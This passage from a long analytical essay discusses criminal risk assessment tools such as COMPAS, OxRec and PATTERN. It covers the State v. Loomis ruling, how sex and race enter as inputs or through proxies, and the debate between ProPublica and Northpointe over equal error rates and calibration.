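Eric Loomis's challenge to COMPAS could have tested that question. The Wisconsin Supreme Court sets out the facts in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The court dismissed the other charges but "read them in", meaning it could still consider them at sentencing.

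Loomis's pre-sentence report contained COMPAS scores showing a high risk of pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violence. It warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The prosecutor still cited them as factors in sentencing. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He imposed consecutive terms totalling eleven years, six in prison and five under supervision. (Stevenson and Slobogin wrongly give the sentence as fifteen to twenty years.) The judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

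Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had denied him due process in three ways.

Northpointe, which made COMPAS, treated the formula as a trade secret, so Loomis could not check whether his score was accurate. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a death sentence based partly on information the defendant had not seen. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that Loomis and the judge had seen the same report. It said Loomis could check the report's 21 listed questions and answers, such as the entry that he had 12 previous arrests, and argue that the scores were wrong.

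Defendants cannot find a mistake in the formula by checking their answers. A Dutch defendant could have confirmed every fact about himself without noticing that OxRec's formulas were swapped. The court also relied on Northpointe's statement that the scores rest largely on criminal history, but in Stevenson and Slobogin's later analysis, age explained far more of the violence score than criminal history and the current charge did.

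Loomis argued that the court had sentenced him based on group data. The justices agreed that COMPAS can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person. They noted that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested early and had broken supervision rules could get a medium or high violence score without ever having committed a violent offence. But they thought a score could help a judge reach an individual sentence as long as it was not the deciding factor.

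The parties in *State v. Loomis* disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it compared each person with a norming group of the same sex. The court held that either use was acceptable because it made the scores more accurate. This reasoning is incomplete, because whether norming improves accuracy depends on how the tool does it. The court added that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on his sex. This reason is weak, since a judge who relies on a score indirectly relies on its inputs, and Loomis could not see the formula.

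Loomis cited *Craig* but did not bring an equal protection claim, so the court did not apply the rule from *Craig* or decide whether equal protection allows a risk assessment tool to use sex as an input.

### The limits and warnings in *Loomis*

All the participating justices voted to uphold the sentence. They allowed judges to consider COMPAS when diverting low-risk people from prison, deciding whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and setting conditions of supervision. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of COMPAS.

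These rules are hard to apply together. Deciding that someone cannot live safely in the community is often the same as deciding to send him to prison, and Loomis's judge had cited the score when ruling out probation. The court accepted this because the judge had other reasons for ruling it out.

It also required every pre-sentence report containing COMPAS scores to list these limits and give five warnings:

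- Northpointe has not disclosed how it weights the inputs or calculates the scores.
- The scores come from group data and cannot identify a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies question whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS uses a national comparison sample, nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and developers must keep updating the norms.
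- Northpointe built COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

None of the five warnings mentions sex or the weight given to age, so a judge who read them all could still miss the problem that James's case illustrates.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote in a separate opinion that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, in another, wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She reported that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. The court had refused, over her dissent, to let Northpointe file a brief.

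### How later courts have treated *Loomis*

The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review *Loomis* in 2017. That June, in *State v Walls*, the Kansas Court of Appeals required more disclosure, without citing *Loomis*. A trial court had put John Walls under a more intensive form of probation because of his LSI-R score but had shown his lawyer only the cover page. The appeal court held that due process entitled Walls to see the questions, his answers and the points for each. The ruling excluded proprietary material, which he had not requested, so it would not necessarily have given Loomis the COMPAS formula.

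Other courts have avoided the constitutional question. In *State of Iowa vs. Montez Javon Lamont Guise* (2018), a defendant cited *Loomis* to argue that his judge should have received warnings about a risk tool. The Iowa Supreme Court did not rule on the point because his lawyer had not raised it at sentencing. Justice Brent Appel called the argument "certainly not frivolous" and said courts should not accept a tool's conclusions without statistical context. The Iowa Court of Appeals (2021) held that state law allows risk assessments as "pertinent information" at sentencing. In March 2025 the Iowa Court of Appeals (2025) upheld a sentence despite the defendant's complaint that the tool had counted his unemployment before prison, although he now had a prison job.

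The Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to COMPAS in *People of Michigan v. Jose Humberto Canedo* (2021). Justice Megan Cavanagh agreed because the defendant had not fully raised the issues, but she drew on *Loomis* to question the tool's secrecy. She doubted that a defendant could challenge a prediction without knowing how the tool had produced it. As a concurrence, her opinion does not bind other courts.

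### Why sex might differ from race

The PCRA studies provide one reason to treat sex differently from race. The gap in average scores between men and women was about as large as the gap between Black and white people in Skeem and Lowenkamp's matched sample. But Black and white people with the same score had similar arrest rates, while men and women with the same score did not. Adding sex to the PCRA would therefore correct a much larger prediction error than adding race would.

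How much accuracy separate norms for women add depends on the tool and the population. Many people who accept such norms would presumably still refuse to raise a person's estimate for being Black, even if doing so made the tool much more accurate. They need a reason besides accuracy to treat race differently from sex. One possible reason is that racial classifications have a history of ranking Black people below others, and raising their scores would add to that history. Another is that unequal policing may account for some of the racial gap in arrests but is less likely to explain why men commit more violence.

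A third reason is that separate norms can spare women unnecessary restrictions without giving men more punishment than they deserve. But in the invented table, separate norms also raise the estimate for higher-scoring men from 45 to 50 percent, and before trial there is no deserved punishment to limit the restrictions placed on them. Anyone who defends using sex has to explain which of these reasons would still rule out race if race predicted reoffending just as well.

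## Race, and other inputs that stand in for it

Yang and Dobbie's *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020) surveys eight tools that American police, courts and parole boards commonly use, none of which has race as an input. Leaving race out, which supporters often cite as evidence of fairness, does not make a tool neutral, because other inputs can take on part of the weight that race would have had.

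### Direct and proxy effects

The direct effect of race is the number of points a tool adds to or subtracts from a person's risk estimate because of race itself. A proxy effect is the extra weight another input gains when designers leave race out.

Suppose the most accurate formula for some population starts at 10 percent, adds 5 points for each past conviction and adds 10 for belonging to a particular racial group. People with more convictions are also more likely to belong to the group. The chance is 0.2 for someone with no convictions and rises by 0.1 with each conviction. If analysts delete group membership and refit the formula, meaning that they estimate all its weights again, the weight of a conviction becomes

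5 + 10 × 0.1 = 6.

The extra point is the proxy effect. A conviction now counts both for what it predicts by itself and as a sign that the person may belong to the group. The starting value also rises, from 10 to 12, because a fifth of people with no convictions belong to the group. Economists call the extra point omitted-variable bias. It equals the weight of the deleted input multiplied by the average change in that input for each additional unit of the remaining input.

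A proxy effect can occur only if race predicts the outcome among people who are alike on the other inputs and is also correlated with at least one of those inputs. In Skeem and Lowenkamp's matched federal sample, race added almost nothing to the PCRA score as a predictor of new arrests, so proxy effects there were probably small.

When a tool leaves out race, inputs correlated with race can pick up some of its predictive weight, whether or not race causes reoffending. When Virginia's sentencing commission built its tool, it found that race strongly predicted reoffending. The commission thought race was "standing in" for poverty, bad schools and unemployment, which it could not measure well, and left race out even though this made the tool less accurate. But until 2012 the tool counted employment and marital status, which could have picked up some of the weight that race would have had.

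One remedy would be to delete every input correlated with race. Yang and Dobbie looked for uncorrelated inputs in data from New York City and found none.

### Scoring everyone at the same average

Yang and Dobbie propose keeping race in the data while analysts estimate the weights, so that the other inputs do not absorb its effect. When officials score people, they enter the same value for race for everyone, which is the group's share of the population. If the group makes up 40 percent of the invented population, everyone gets 4 of the 10 points for race, and each conviction adds 5.

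| Past convictions | Membership counted, non-member | Membership counted, member | Membership deleted | Everyone at the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20% | 12% | 14% |
| 3 | 25% | 35% | 30% | 29% |
| 5 | 35% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

If members have one more conviction than non-members on average, the gap between the two groups' average estimates is 15 points when the tool counts membership, 6 when it doesn't, and 5 under Yang and Dobbie's method. The method removes only one of the six points because the other five come from the members' longer records, the disparity that most concerns Harcourt. Yang and Dobbie do not consider the remaining gap unwarranted.

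They tested the method on 264,379 cases of Black and white men whom New York judges had released before trial between 2008 and 2013. Their inputs resembled the PSA's but also included details of the charge and the average income in the county of arrest. Black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss court than white defendants who were alike on these inputs.

Removing race from the formula changed the other weights only slightly. The largest change was for a drink-driving charge, which lowered the estimated chance of missing court by 6.4 percentage points with race in the formula and 7.2 without it. White defendants were three times as likely as Black defendants to face this charge, so when race was removed, the charge partly stood in for being white.

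Yang and Dobbie then simulated releasing the half of defendants with the lowest estimates. Black men made up 76 percent of the whole sample.

| How analysts built the formula | Black share of those released | Released defendants who missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Race counted | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Race deleted | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Everyone at the average | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Weights from white defendants only | 70.3% | 8.42% |

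Most of the improvement comes from deleting race, which all the common tools already do. Averaging adds only 0.9 points. Yang and Dobbie calculate that across the city this would have meant releasing 3,500 more Black defendants over the five years, with 76 more missed appearances. Their simulation holds total releases constant, so 3,500 fewer white defendants would have been released. The gain shrinks to 0.4 points if courts release 70 percent of defendants and almost disappears at 90 percent. The method therefore seems to add few missed appearances, but it would do little to reduce racial disparities in release, at least with inputs like these.

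The last row of the table shows the results of another of their proposals, which is to estimate the weights from white defendants alone and apply them to everyone. The reasoning is that biased policing is less likely to have distorted white defendants' records. Some weights changed a great deal. Being ten years older lowered the chance of missing court by 2.6 points in the full sample but by 1.2 among white defendants.

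However, this method corrects only the formula's weights, not the records it uses. Where police arrest Black men more readily than white men, the formula would still treat the same number of arrests as evidence of the same number of offences. Yang and Dobbie accept that neither of their methods corrects for inaccurate records or for arrests that misrepresent offending.

### Whether averaging is lawful in the United States

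American courts apply strict scrutiny to most government decisions that classify people by race. The government must show that the classification is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, which it often fails to do. A designer who puts race into a formula, even temporarily, risks subjecting the formula to this test.

Yang and Dobbie argue that averaging should not trigger strict scrutiny, because two people who differ only in race always get the same score. They add that courts have allowed some official uses of race, such as census questions and police descriptions of suspects, without applying strict scrutiny. Legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, by contrast, write that the process "explicitly discriminates" to prevent the effects of discrimination. A white defendant who would have been released under the ordinary formula could make a similar complaint, because designers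 would have looked at race before lowering the weight of other people's convictions.

Yang and Dobbie knew of no tool that used either of their methods, but Pennsylvania's sentencing commission had come close to using one. In a 2016 report they cite, the commission said that it had controlled for race and county when estimating the effects of the other inputs, but had left both out of the risk scale.

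### How OxRec leaves out migration background

The Dutch version of OxRec treats migration background similarly. The original Swedish formula gave it a weight, but the probation service did not want to distinguish directly between people by ethnicity, which the Dutch constitution forbids. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, everyone therefore receives 30.75 percent of that weight, because that was the share of the Swedish prisoners with a migration background.

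If the full weight is 10 points and everyone gets about 3, the estimate is about 7 points lower than the original formula's for a person with a migration background and 3 points higher for anyone else. The inspectors criticised the method for this reason. They considered it suitable for calculating the risk of a whole population but thought it caused errors when officers applied it to individuals. They advised refitting the formula, since every weight depends on which other inputs are present.

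They are right about the errors, but any formula that treats people alike regardless of origin will have some. Refitting would reduce the errors on average by letting other inputs stand in for migration background. Suppose the formula also adds 4 points for a low income and 3 for a deprived neighbourhood. A low income goes with a 0.1 higher chance of having a migration background, and a deprived neighbourhood with a 0.2 higher chance, in each case among people alike on the other inputs. After refitting without migration background, the weights would be:

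- **Low income:** 4 + 10 × 0.1 = 5
- **Deprived neighbourhood:** 3 + 10 × 0.2 = 5

A man with both disadvantages would get 10 points for them instead of 7. The inspectors identified these two inputs as likely proxies for race or nationality, so their advice could make that problem worse. Deleting both before refitting would not fully solve it, because education and employment could then take on some of the weight. All this assumes that migration background raised the estimate in Sweden. If it lowered the estimate, refitting would lower the two weights instead.

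OxRec needs new weights, because the current ones were estimated from data on Swedish prisoners. It would probably be best to estimate them from Dutch data that includes migration background, and then enter the Dutch average of that variable for everyone. Researchers would need to know the origins of the people in their data, but probation officers would not have to ask their clients. Using a Swedish average matters much less than using Swedish weights, because a different average would change everyone's total by the same amount, and the usual adjustment to the Dutch reoffending rate would offset that change.

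The Dutch software instead sets severe mental illness to zero for everyone. People without such an illness get the same estimate as under the original formula, while people with one get an estimate that is too low by the full weight. Averaging would barely help them, because an average spreads the error widely only when the trait is common. If 3 percent of people have a severe mental illness, everyone would get 3 percent of the weight, and those who are ill would still be missing the other 97 percent.

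### PATTERN and the limits of deletion

Some designers have also deleted inputs correlated with race. The U.S. Parole Commission dropped employment, education, housing and family circumstances from its Salient Factor Score for this reason, but it kept past convictions and imprisonment. Mayson and others doubt that deleting inputs is a good remedy.

The U.S. Justice Department introduced PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) in 2019 under the First Step Act, which lets many federal prisoners with low scores use credits from prison programmes to leave earlier. In January 2020, after critics raised concerns about racial disparities, the department removed two inputs, age at first conviction and whether the person had surrendered voluntarily to begin the sentence. People can surrender voluntarily only if a court has left them free until then, so the second input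 partly recorded an earlier decision about detention.

In December 2021, according to the philosophical paper *Should Algorithms that Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?*, the department reported that the tool's error rates still differed between white and non-white prisoners. Deleting the two inputs therefore did not eliminate the gaps, and finding out whether it narrowed them would require scoring the same prisoners with and without those inputs.

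Deleting an input does not necessarily narrow even the gap in average scores. Suppose a tool adds 5 points for each conviction and 8 for a first conviction at an early age. Members of one group average one more conviction than other people and are 20 percentage points more likely to have had an early first conviction. The gap in average scores is 5 + 8 × 0.2 = 6.6 points.

Now the designers delete the early-conviction input and refit the model. If each additional conviction goes with a 15-percentage-point higher chance of an early first conviction, the weight on each conviction rises from 5 to 5 + 8 × 0.15 = 6.2. The deleted input had contributed 1.6 points to the gap between the groups, but removing it narrows the gap by only 0.4, from 6.6 to 6.2. If the group had been just 10 percentage points more likely to have an early first conviction, the gap would have widened from 5.8 to 6.2. Deletion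 narrows the gap only when the groups differ more on the deleted input than one would expect from their remaining inputs.

### Using race openly to correct scores

Several scholars would go further than averaging and let officials use a defendant's own race. A tool could have separate weights for each racial group, so that unstable housing might count only in groups where it predicts reoffending. Or it could use the same weights for everyone but a different cut-off for each group, such as a score of 6 for white defendants and 8 for Black defendants.

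| Method | Race used to build the tool | Person's race used in the result | Same inputs, same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete race | No | No | Yes |
| Score everyone at the average | Yes | No | Yes |
| Separate weights | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Separate cut-offs | Yes | Yes | Not always |

Supporters of separate weights argue that the same fact may be different evidence about different people. If police search Black men more often, a Black man's drug conviction is weaker evidence of how his conduct compares with other people's. The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson, whom Yang and Dobbie quote, argues that treating people as individuals may therefore require considering race. In a 2020 study, Skeem and Lowenkamp found that a tool with access to race could predict about as well while reducing racial differences in error rates. Aziz Huq, who also supports considering race, has pointed out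 that American law had not settled whether merely making race available to a decision process is unconstitutional.

Deborah Hellman, also a legal scholar, accepts that courts would probably reject separate cut-offs but thinks they could allow separate weights. She argues that a racial classification is unequal treatment only if it affects the person directly and relies on a generalisation about a racial group. A census does not meet this test because its effects on any individual are remote. Nor does a police description of a suspect, which can affect someone directly but rests on what a witness saw rather than on beliefs about a race. Hellman argues that with separate weights, race only determines which other facts count, so its effect on the defendant is remote, as it is with a census.

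*Should Algorithms that Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?* answers with an example. Two defendants, one white and one Black, each have two convictions for drug possession and 6 points from other inputs. Each drug conviction adds 2 points for the white defendant and 1 for the Black defendant. The high-risk category begins at 10, so the white defendant, with 10 points, counts as high risk and the Black defendant, with 8, does not. Only race explains the difference, so its effect could hardly be more direct. The weights also seem to rest on a generalisation about Black people's convictions, the other feature Hellman says is missing. The paper nevertheless suggests that separate weights might survive strict scrutiny, because they differ morally from separate cut-offs.

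Humerick (2020), in *Reprogramming Fairness*, offers another model, race-conscious scoring based on affirmative action in university admissions. In 2023 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The decision did not concern risk assessment, but it makes any plan that uses an individual's race harder to defend. Averaging is less open to legal challenge because it does not require knowing the defendant's race.

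Using race does not necessarily help Black defendants. In the New York simulation, the formula that included race released the fewest of them. Anyone who supports using race because it improves accuracy would have to accept that result. Using it to correct for biased policing requires evidence of how large the correction should be, and rearrest data may not provide that evidence, because the same bias can affect both past and new arrests.

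The designers would have to base the correction on other evidence, such as surveys of drug offences. But the surveys leave room for dispute, because comparing drug arrests with the number of users would justify a large correction, while comparing them with cannabis purchases would justify almost none.

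## Equal error rates and equal meaning of scores

COMPAS has no input for race, so critics who suspected it of racial bias had mostly looked for inputs that might stand in for race. In May 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) instead compared people's scores with what they later did. Outsiders can make this comparison even when the formula is secret.

### ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS

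The article opens with two arrests in Broward County, Florida. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a record of juvenile misdemeanours, had tried, with a friend, to ride off on a child's bicycle and scooter. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted $86 worth of tools. COMPAS scored Borden's risk at 8 out of 10 and Prater's at 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, while Prater was in prison for stealing electronics from a warehouse. Borden was also 23 years younger than Prater, and youth raises COMPAS scores considerably.

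The stronger evidence is statistical, and ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the journalists gathered it. They obtained the scores of everyone assessed in the county in 2013 and 2014, kept those of the 11,757 people assessed before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a person as reoffending if a new offence, other than a traffic ticket or a failure to appear in court, led to a jail booking within two years.

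COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica combined medium and high into one "higher risk" category because, according to the company's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in those scores than in low ones. The final comparison covered 7,214 people, of whom 6,150 were Black or white.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
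| Higher risk, did not | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have had a medium or high score. White defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black defendants who did to have had a low score. ProPublica borrowed its method from a 2006 study of 532 men on a work-release programme, in which the LSI-R had wrongly classed 43 percent of African Americans and 28 percent of white men as high risk.

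Differences in age and criminal record explain some of the gap. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used the same data to compare Black and white defendants who had not reoffended. The odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for the Black defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge. The remaining gap does not prove that COMPAS treats race itself as a risk. The data lack many of the facts that the questionnaire collects, and her adjustment assumes that each year of age has the same effect, although at least the COMPAS violence scores fall with age most steeply before 30.

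### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe replied in July 2016 that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. According to ProPublica's own published figures, among defendants with a medium or high score, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended. A judge who saw such a score could therefore draw nearly the same conclusion about a defendant of either race. This property is called predictive parity.

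Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues made a similar defence based on calibration in The Washington Post (2016). They found that Black and white defendants were about equally likely to reoffend at each of the ten scores. The rates differed more among defendants labelled "low" risk, with 35 percent of Black defendants and 29 percent of white defendants reoffending. This is probably because the label covers four scores and white defendants were concentrated at the bottom of the scale.

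Northpointe's standard also counts against how Broward County used COMPAS for women. A high score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for Black and white defendants, but a lower likelihood for women than for men. ProPublica estimated that 61 percent of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48 percent of women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which the county did not use.

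### Criticisms of the data

The racial gap did not depend on ProPublica's decision to count medium scores as "higher risk", a threshold some critics thought too low. When ProPublica counted only high scores, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to have received one.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a more serious problem in how ProPublica had assembled its two-year data. ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up if they had not reoffended, but kept them if they had. The data therefore contain too many reoffenders, which inflates both groups' base rates and the share of people rated higher-risk who reoffended.

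The mistake weakens ProPublica's main finding much less. A false positive rate is calculated only among people who did not reoffend, so surplus reoffenders cannot change it. They would change the false negative rate only if their scores differed from those of the other reoffenders. ProPublica also found, in a sample of 400 cases, that it had matched nearly 4 percent of people to the wrong records, too few to explain a gap of 21 percentage points. Unequal policing is harder to rule out, since it could distort both sides' figures.

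### Why a tool cannot meet both demands

ProPublica and Northpointe were both right about the numbers. ProPublica wanted people who behave alike to have the same chance of a wrong rating, whatever their group, and Northpointe wanted a rating to mean the same thing in each group. An imperfect tool cannot meet both standards if the groups reoffend at different rates.

Suppose courts release 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 500 reoffend in group A but 300 in group B. In both groups, the tool rates 70 percent of the reoffenders high risk, and 70 percent of the people it rates high risk reoffend.

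| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone rated high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 150 | 90 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 13% |

Of every ten people the tool rates high risk, seven will reoffend and three will not. Group A has more reoffenders, so the tool wrongly rates more of its members high risk. Group A also has fewer non-reoffenders, so these mistakes affect a larger share of them.

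Chouldechova expresses the relationship as an equation. Let *p* be the base rate, PPV the share of high-risk people who reoffend (the "positive predictive value"), and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Then

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

The false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high risk, equals *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR). Here *p* is the share of defendants who reoffend, PPV is the share of those rated high risk who reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders not rated high risk. The first factor is the number of reoffenders for each non-reoffender. The second is the number of wrong high-risk ratings for each correct one, which is three for every seven if PPV is 70 percent. The third is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates high risk. If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but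 *p* is not, FPR has to differ. In the Broward data, *p* was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

Designers can choose which equality to give up. To lower group A's false positive rate to 13 percent while keeping PPV at 70 percent, the tool could wrongly rate only 64 people as high risk, and therefore could correctly rate only 150 as high risk. It would miss the other 350 of the 500 reoffenders. Chouldechova calculates that the same change to COMPAS would make it miss about 70 percent of Black reoffenders, up from 28 percent. She suggests that giving up predictive parity may sometimes be better, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group. Separate cut-offs would equalise the error rates but make the tool somewhat less accurate, and in the United States they would face the legal objections to using a defendant's race.

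*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for tools that give percentages. It shows that no method can meet three conditions at once unless the groups' base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. The tool must be calibrated in each group, the average score of non-reoffenders must be the same in both groups, and the average score of reoffenders must also be the same in both.

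A short calculation shows why. If a tool is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to its number of reoffenders: 100 people with a score of 20 percent add 20 to the total and include 20 reoffenders. Let *x* be the average score of non-reoffenders and *y* that of reoffenders. Then

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, so (1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y).

In a group with a base rate of 50 percent, the average score of non-reoffenders, *x*, must equal 1 − *y*, where *y* is the average score of reoffenders. In a group with a base rate of 30 percent, *x* must be three-sevenths of 1 − *y*. If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, both equations hold only when *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, so every non-reoffender scores 0 percent and every reoffender scores 100 percent.

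Kleinberg and colleagues also show that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Their result applies to judges as well as formulas, so a court would still face the conflict if it stopped using its tool. A weaker definition of equal meaning might avoid the conflict, however. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose one that every calibrated tool meets and that is compatible with equal error rates.

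### Hellman's defence of error rates

The proofs do not show which measure matters morally. The case for equal error rates starts from what courts do with the ratings. Suppose, as in the earlier burglary example, that a court gives four years to people rated high risk and two years to everyone else. Chouldechova shows that, among people who would not reoffend, the gap in average sentences between two groups equals the difference between the two sentences (here two years) multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With the Broward error rates, Black defendants who would not reoffend would get sentences about five months longer on average than white defendants who would not. If a high rating led only to an offer of help, the same gap in false positive rates would be much less troubling.

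Deborah Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that the two sides were measuring different kinds of thing. In her view, predictive parity concerns what a judge should believe about a person with a given score. Fairness usually concerns how the judge should treat that person, and she thinks error rates are more relevant to that.

She illustrates this with an invented test given to 100 people in each of two groups, the Greens and the Blues. A high-risk result is right about 75 percent of the time in both groups. But the test wrongly rates 20 of the 34 Greens who will not reoffend (59 percent) as high risk, compared with 5 of the 62 Blues who will not reoffend (8 percent). It misses 9 percent of the Greens who will reoffend and 58 percent of the Blues who will.

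Hellman focuses on the ratio of false positives to false negatives. A court has to decide how much worse it is to detain a harmless person than to release a dangerous one. A high ratio for one group and a low one for another may suggest that the court prefers detention in doubtful cases only for the first group. In ProPublica's figures, the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

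She thinks unequal ratios are a reason to suspect that biased data have affected the scores or that the tool is compounding an earlier injustice, but she does not claim that they are unfair in themselves. Her preferred remedy is a more accurate tool, because it would make fewer mistakes that could fall unequally on different groups.

Her distinction between belief and action is less sharp than it looks, because what a judge should do depends partly on what the judge should believe. If a high rating meant a 70 percent risk for white defendants and a 40 percent risk for Black defendants, a judge who detained everyone with that rating would detain Black defendants who posed a much lower risk than the white defendants. Scores that mean different things for different groups can therefore lead directly to unfair treatment.

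### Why error rates depend on the spread of risk

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) object that error rates depend as much on the people in a group as on how a court treats them. Suppose the tool in the table of two groups is as good as any tool could be. In both groups, everyone rated high risk has a 70 percent chance of reoffending. Everyone else has a 30 percent chance in group A and about a 13 percent chance in group B. If a court detains everyone whose risk is above 50 percent, it applies the same rule to both groups, but the false positive rate is 30 percent in group A and 13 percent in group B.

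To raise group B's rate to 30 percent, the court would have to detain about 138 more people from group B, each with only a 13 percent risk. To lower group A's rate instead, it would have to release people from group A with a 70 percent risk while detaining people from group B with the same risk.

A false positive rate can also improve when nobody is treated better. Suppose police arrest another 500 people in group A on flimsy grounds, each with a 10 percent risk of reoffending, and the tool correctly rates them all low risk. Of these, 450 will not reoffend, so group A's false positive rate falls from 30 percent (150 of 500) to 16 percent (150 of 950). The rate falls because police made 500 unnecessary arrests, while the tool and the cut-off stayed the same.

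This is a problem for Hellman's ratio too. In the original table, the ratio is 1 in group A and 0.43 in group B, although the court weighs the two kinds of error identically. Her measure would raise suspicion almost any time base rates differ. That is still a reason to ask why they differ, since the cause might be heavier policing or years of poor schooling, but the ratio cannot distinguish a biased tool from an accurate one.

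Corbett-Davies and Goel do not think calibration guarantees fairness either. They compare the problem to redlining, in which a bank refuses loans to creditworthy people because of where they live. Suppose 100 defendants come from one neighbourhood. Half have a short record and a 10 percent risk of reoffending, and half have a long record and a 50 percent risk. An official who wants to detain more of them could replace the tool's questions about their records with one about their address. All 100 would then get a score of 30 percent, and since 30 of them will reoffend, the tool would be calibrated. A court with a cut-off of 25 percent would detain all 100, including the 50 whose risk is only 10 percent.

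Their own proposal is to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one cut-off to everyone. By this standard, the redlined tool was flawed because it left out information that would have protected low-risk people. The proposal depends heavily on measuring the right outcome, as they accept, and arrests may not be a fair measure of offending.

### Hedden's coins

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden tries to settle which measures fairness requires by constructing a clearly fair case. Each person receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly sent to room A or room B. A predictor reads each label, uses that chance as the person's score, and predicts heads if it is above 50 percent.

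| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Heads predictions that are correct | 75% | 60% |

The predictor ignores the rooms and uses the only relevant fact, so it cannot be unfair to anyone because of their room. Yet even with equal base rates, both error rates differ between the rooms, because room B has more coins whose chance of heads is close to 50 percent, and those are harder to predict. Hedden concludes that a fair predictor need not have equal error rates. The example also counts against predictive parity, Northpointe's measure, because a prediction of heads is right more often in room A. Of the eleven statistical measures he considers, only calibration holds in every version of the example.

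Hedden thinks calibration is probably necessary for fairness, because without it the same score would be different evidence about people in different groups, but he does not think it is enough. He also accepts that unequal error rates may be a sign of unfairness, and that a fair prediction can lead to an unfair decision. When it does, he suggests that changing the decision rule or the social conditions behind the prediction may be better than changing the scores. Long (2020) likewise rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness in *Fairness in machine learning*.

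Hedden's critics have attacked both halves of his conclusion. A reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts that equal error rates are not necessary in every case, but argues that the coin example does not apply to most automated decision systems in use, for which some of the measures he rejects might still be necessary. Hedden himself points out that race, unlike a randomly assigned room, has been a basis for oppression and influences the facts used in a prediction. Courts also have no label showing a defendant's true risk and instead see an arrest record, which may depend on where the defendant lives. The coin example is enough to show that unequal error rates are not always unfair, without showing that they are harmless when the groups are races and the inputs are police records.

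In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen disputes that calibration has special status. He argues that people do not regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring, and he sees no reason to judge algorithms differently. His premise is open to question, since Chouldechova notes that educational and psychological testing, which employers and universities often rely on, has long treated calibration as a standard criterion of fairness.

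There is a stronger case for requiring calibration than equal error rates in any score that a judge will see, because a judge who does not know that a score means different things for different groups will misjudge people. But the redlining example shows that calibration guarantees little.

### Validations of the PSA by race

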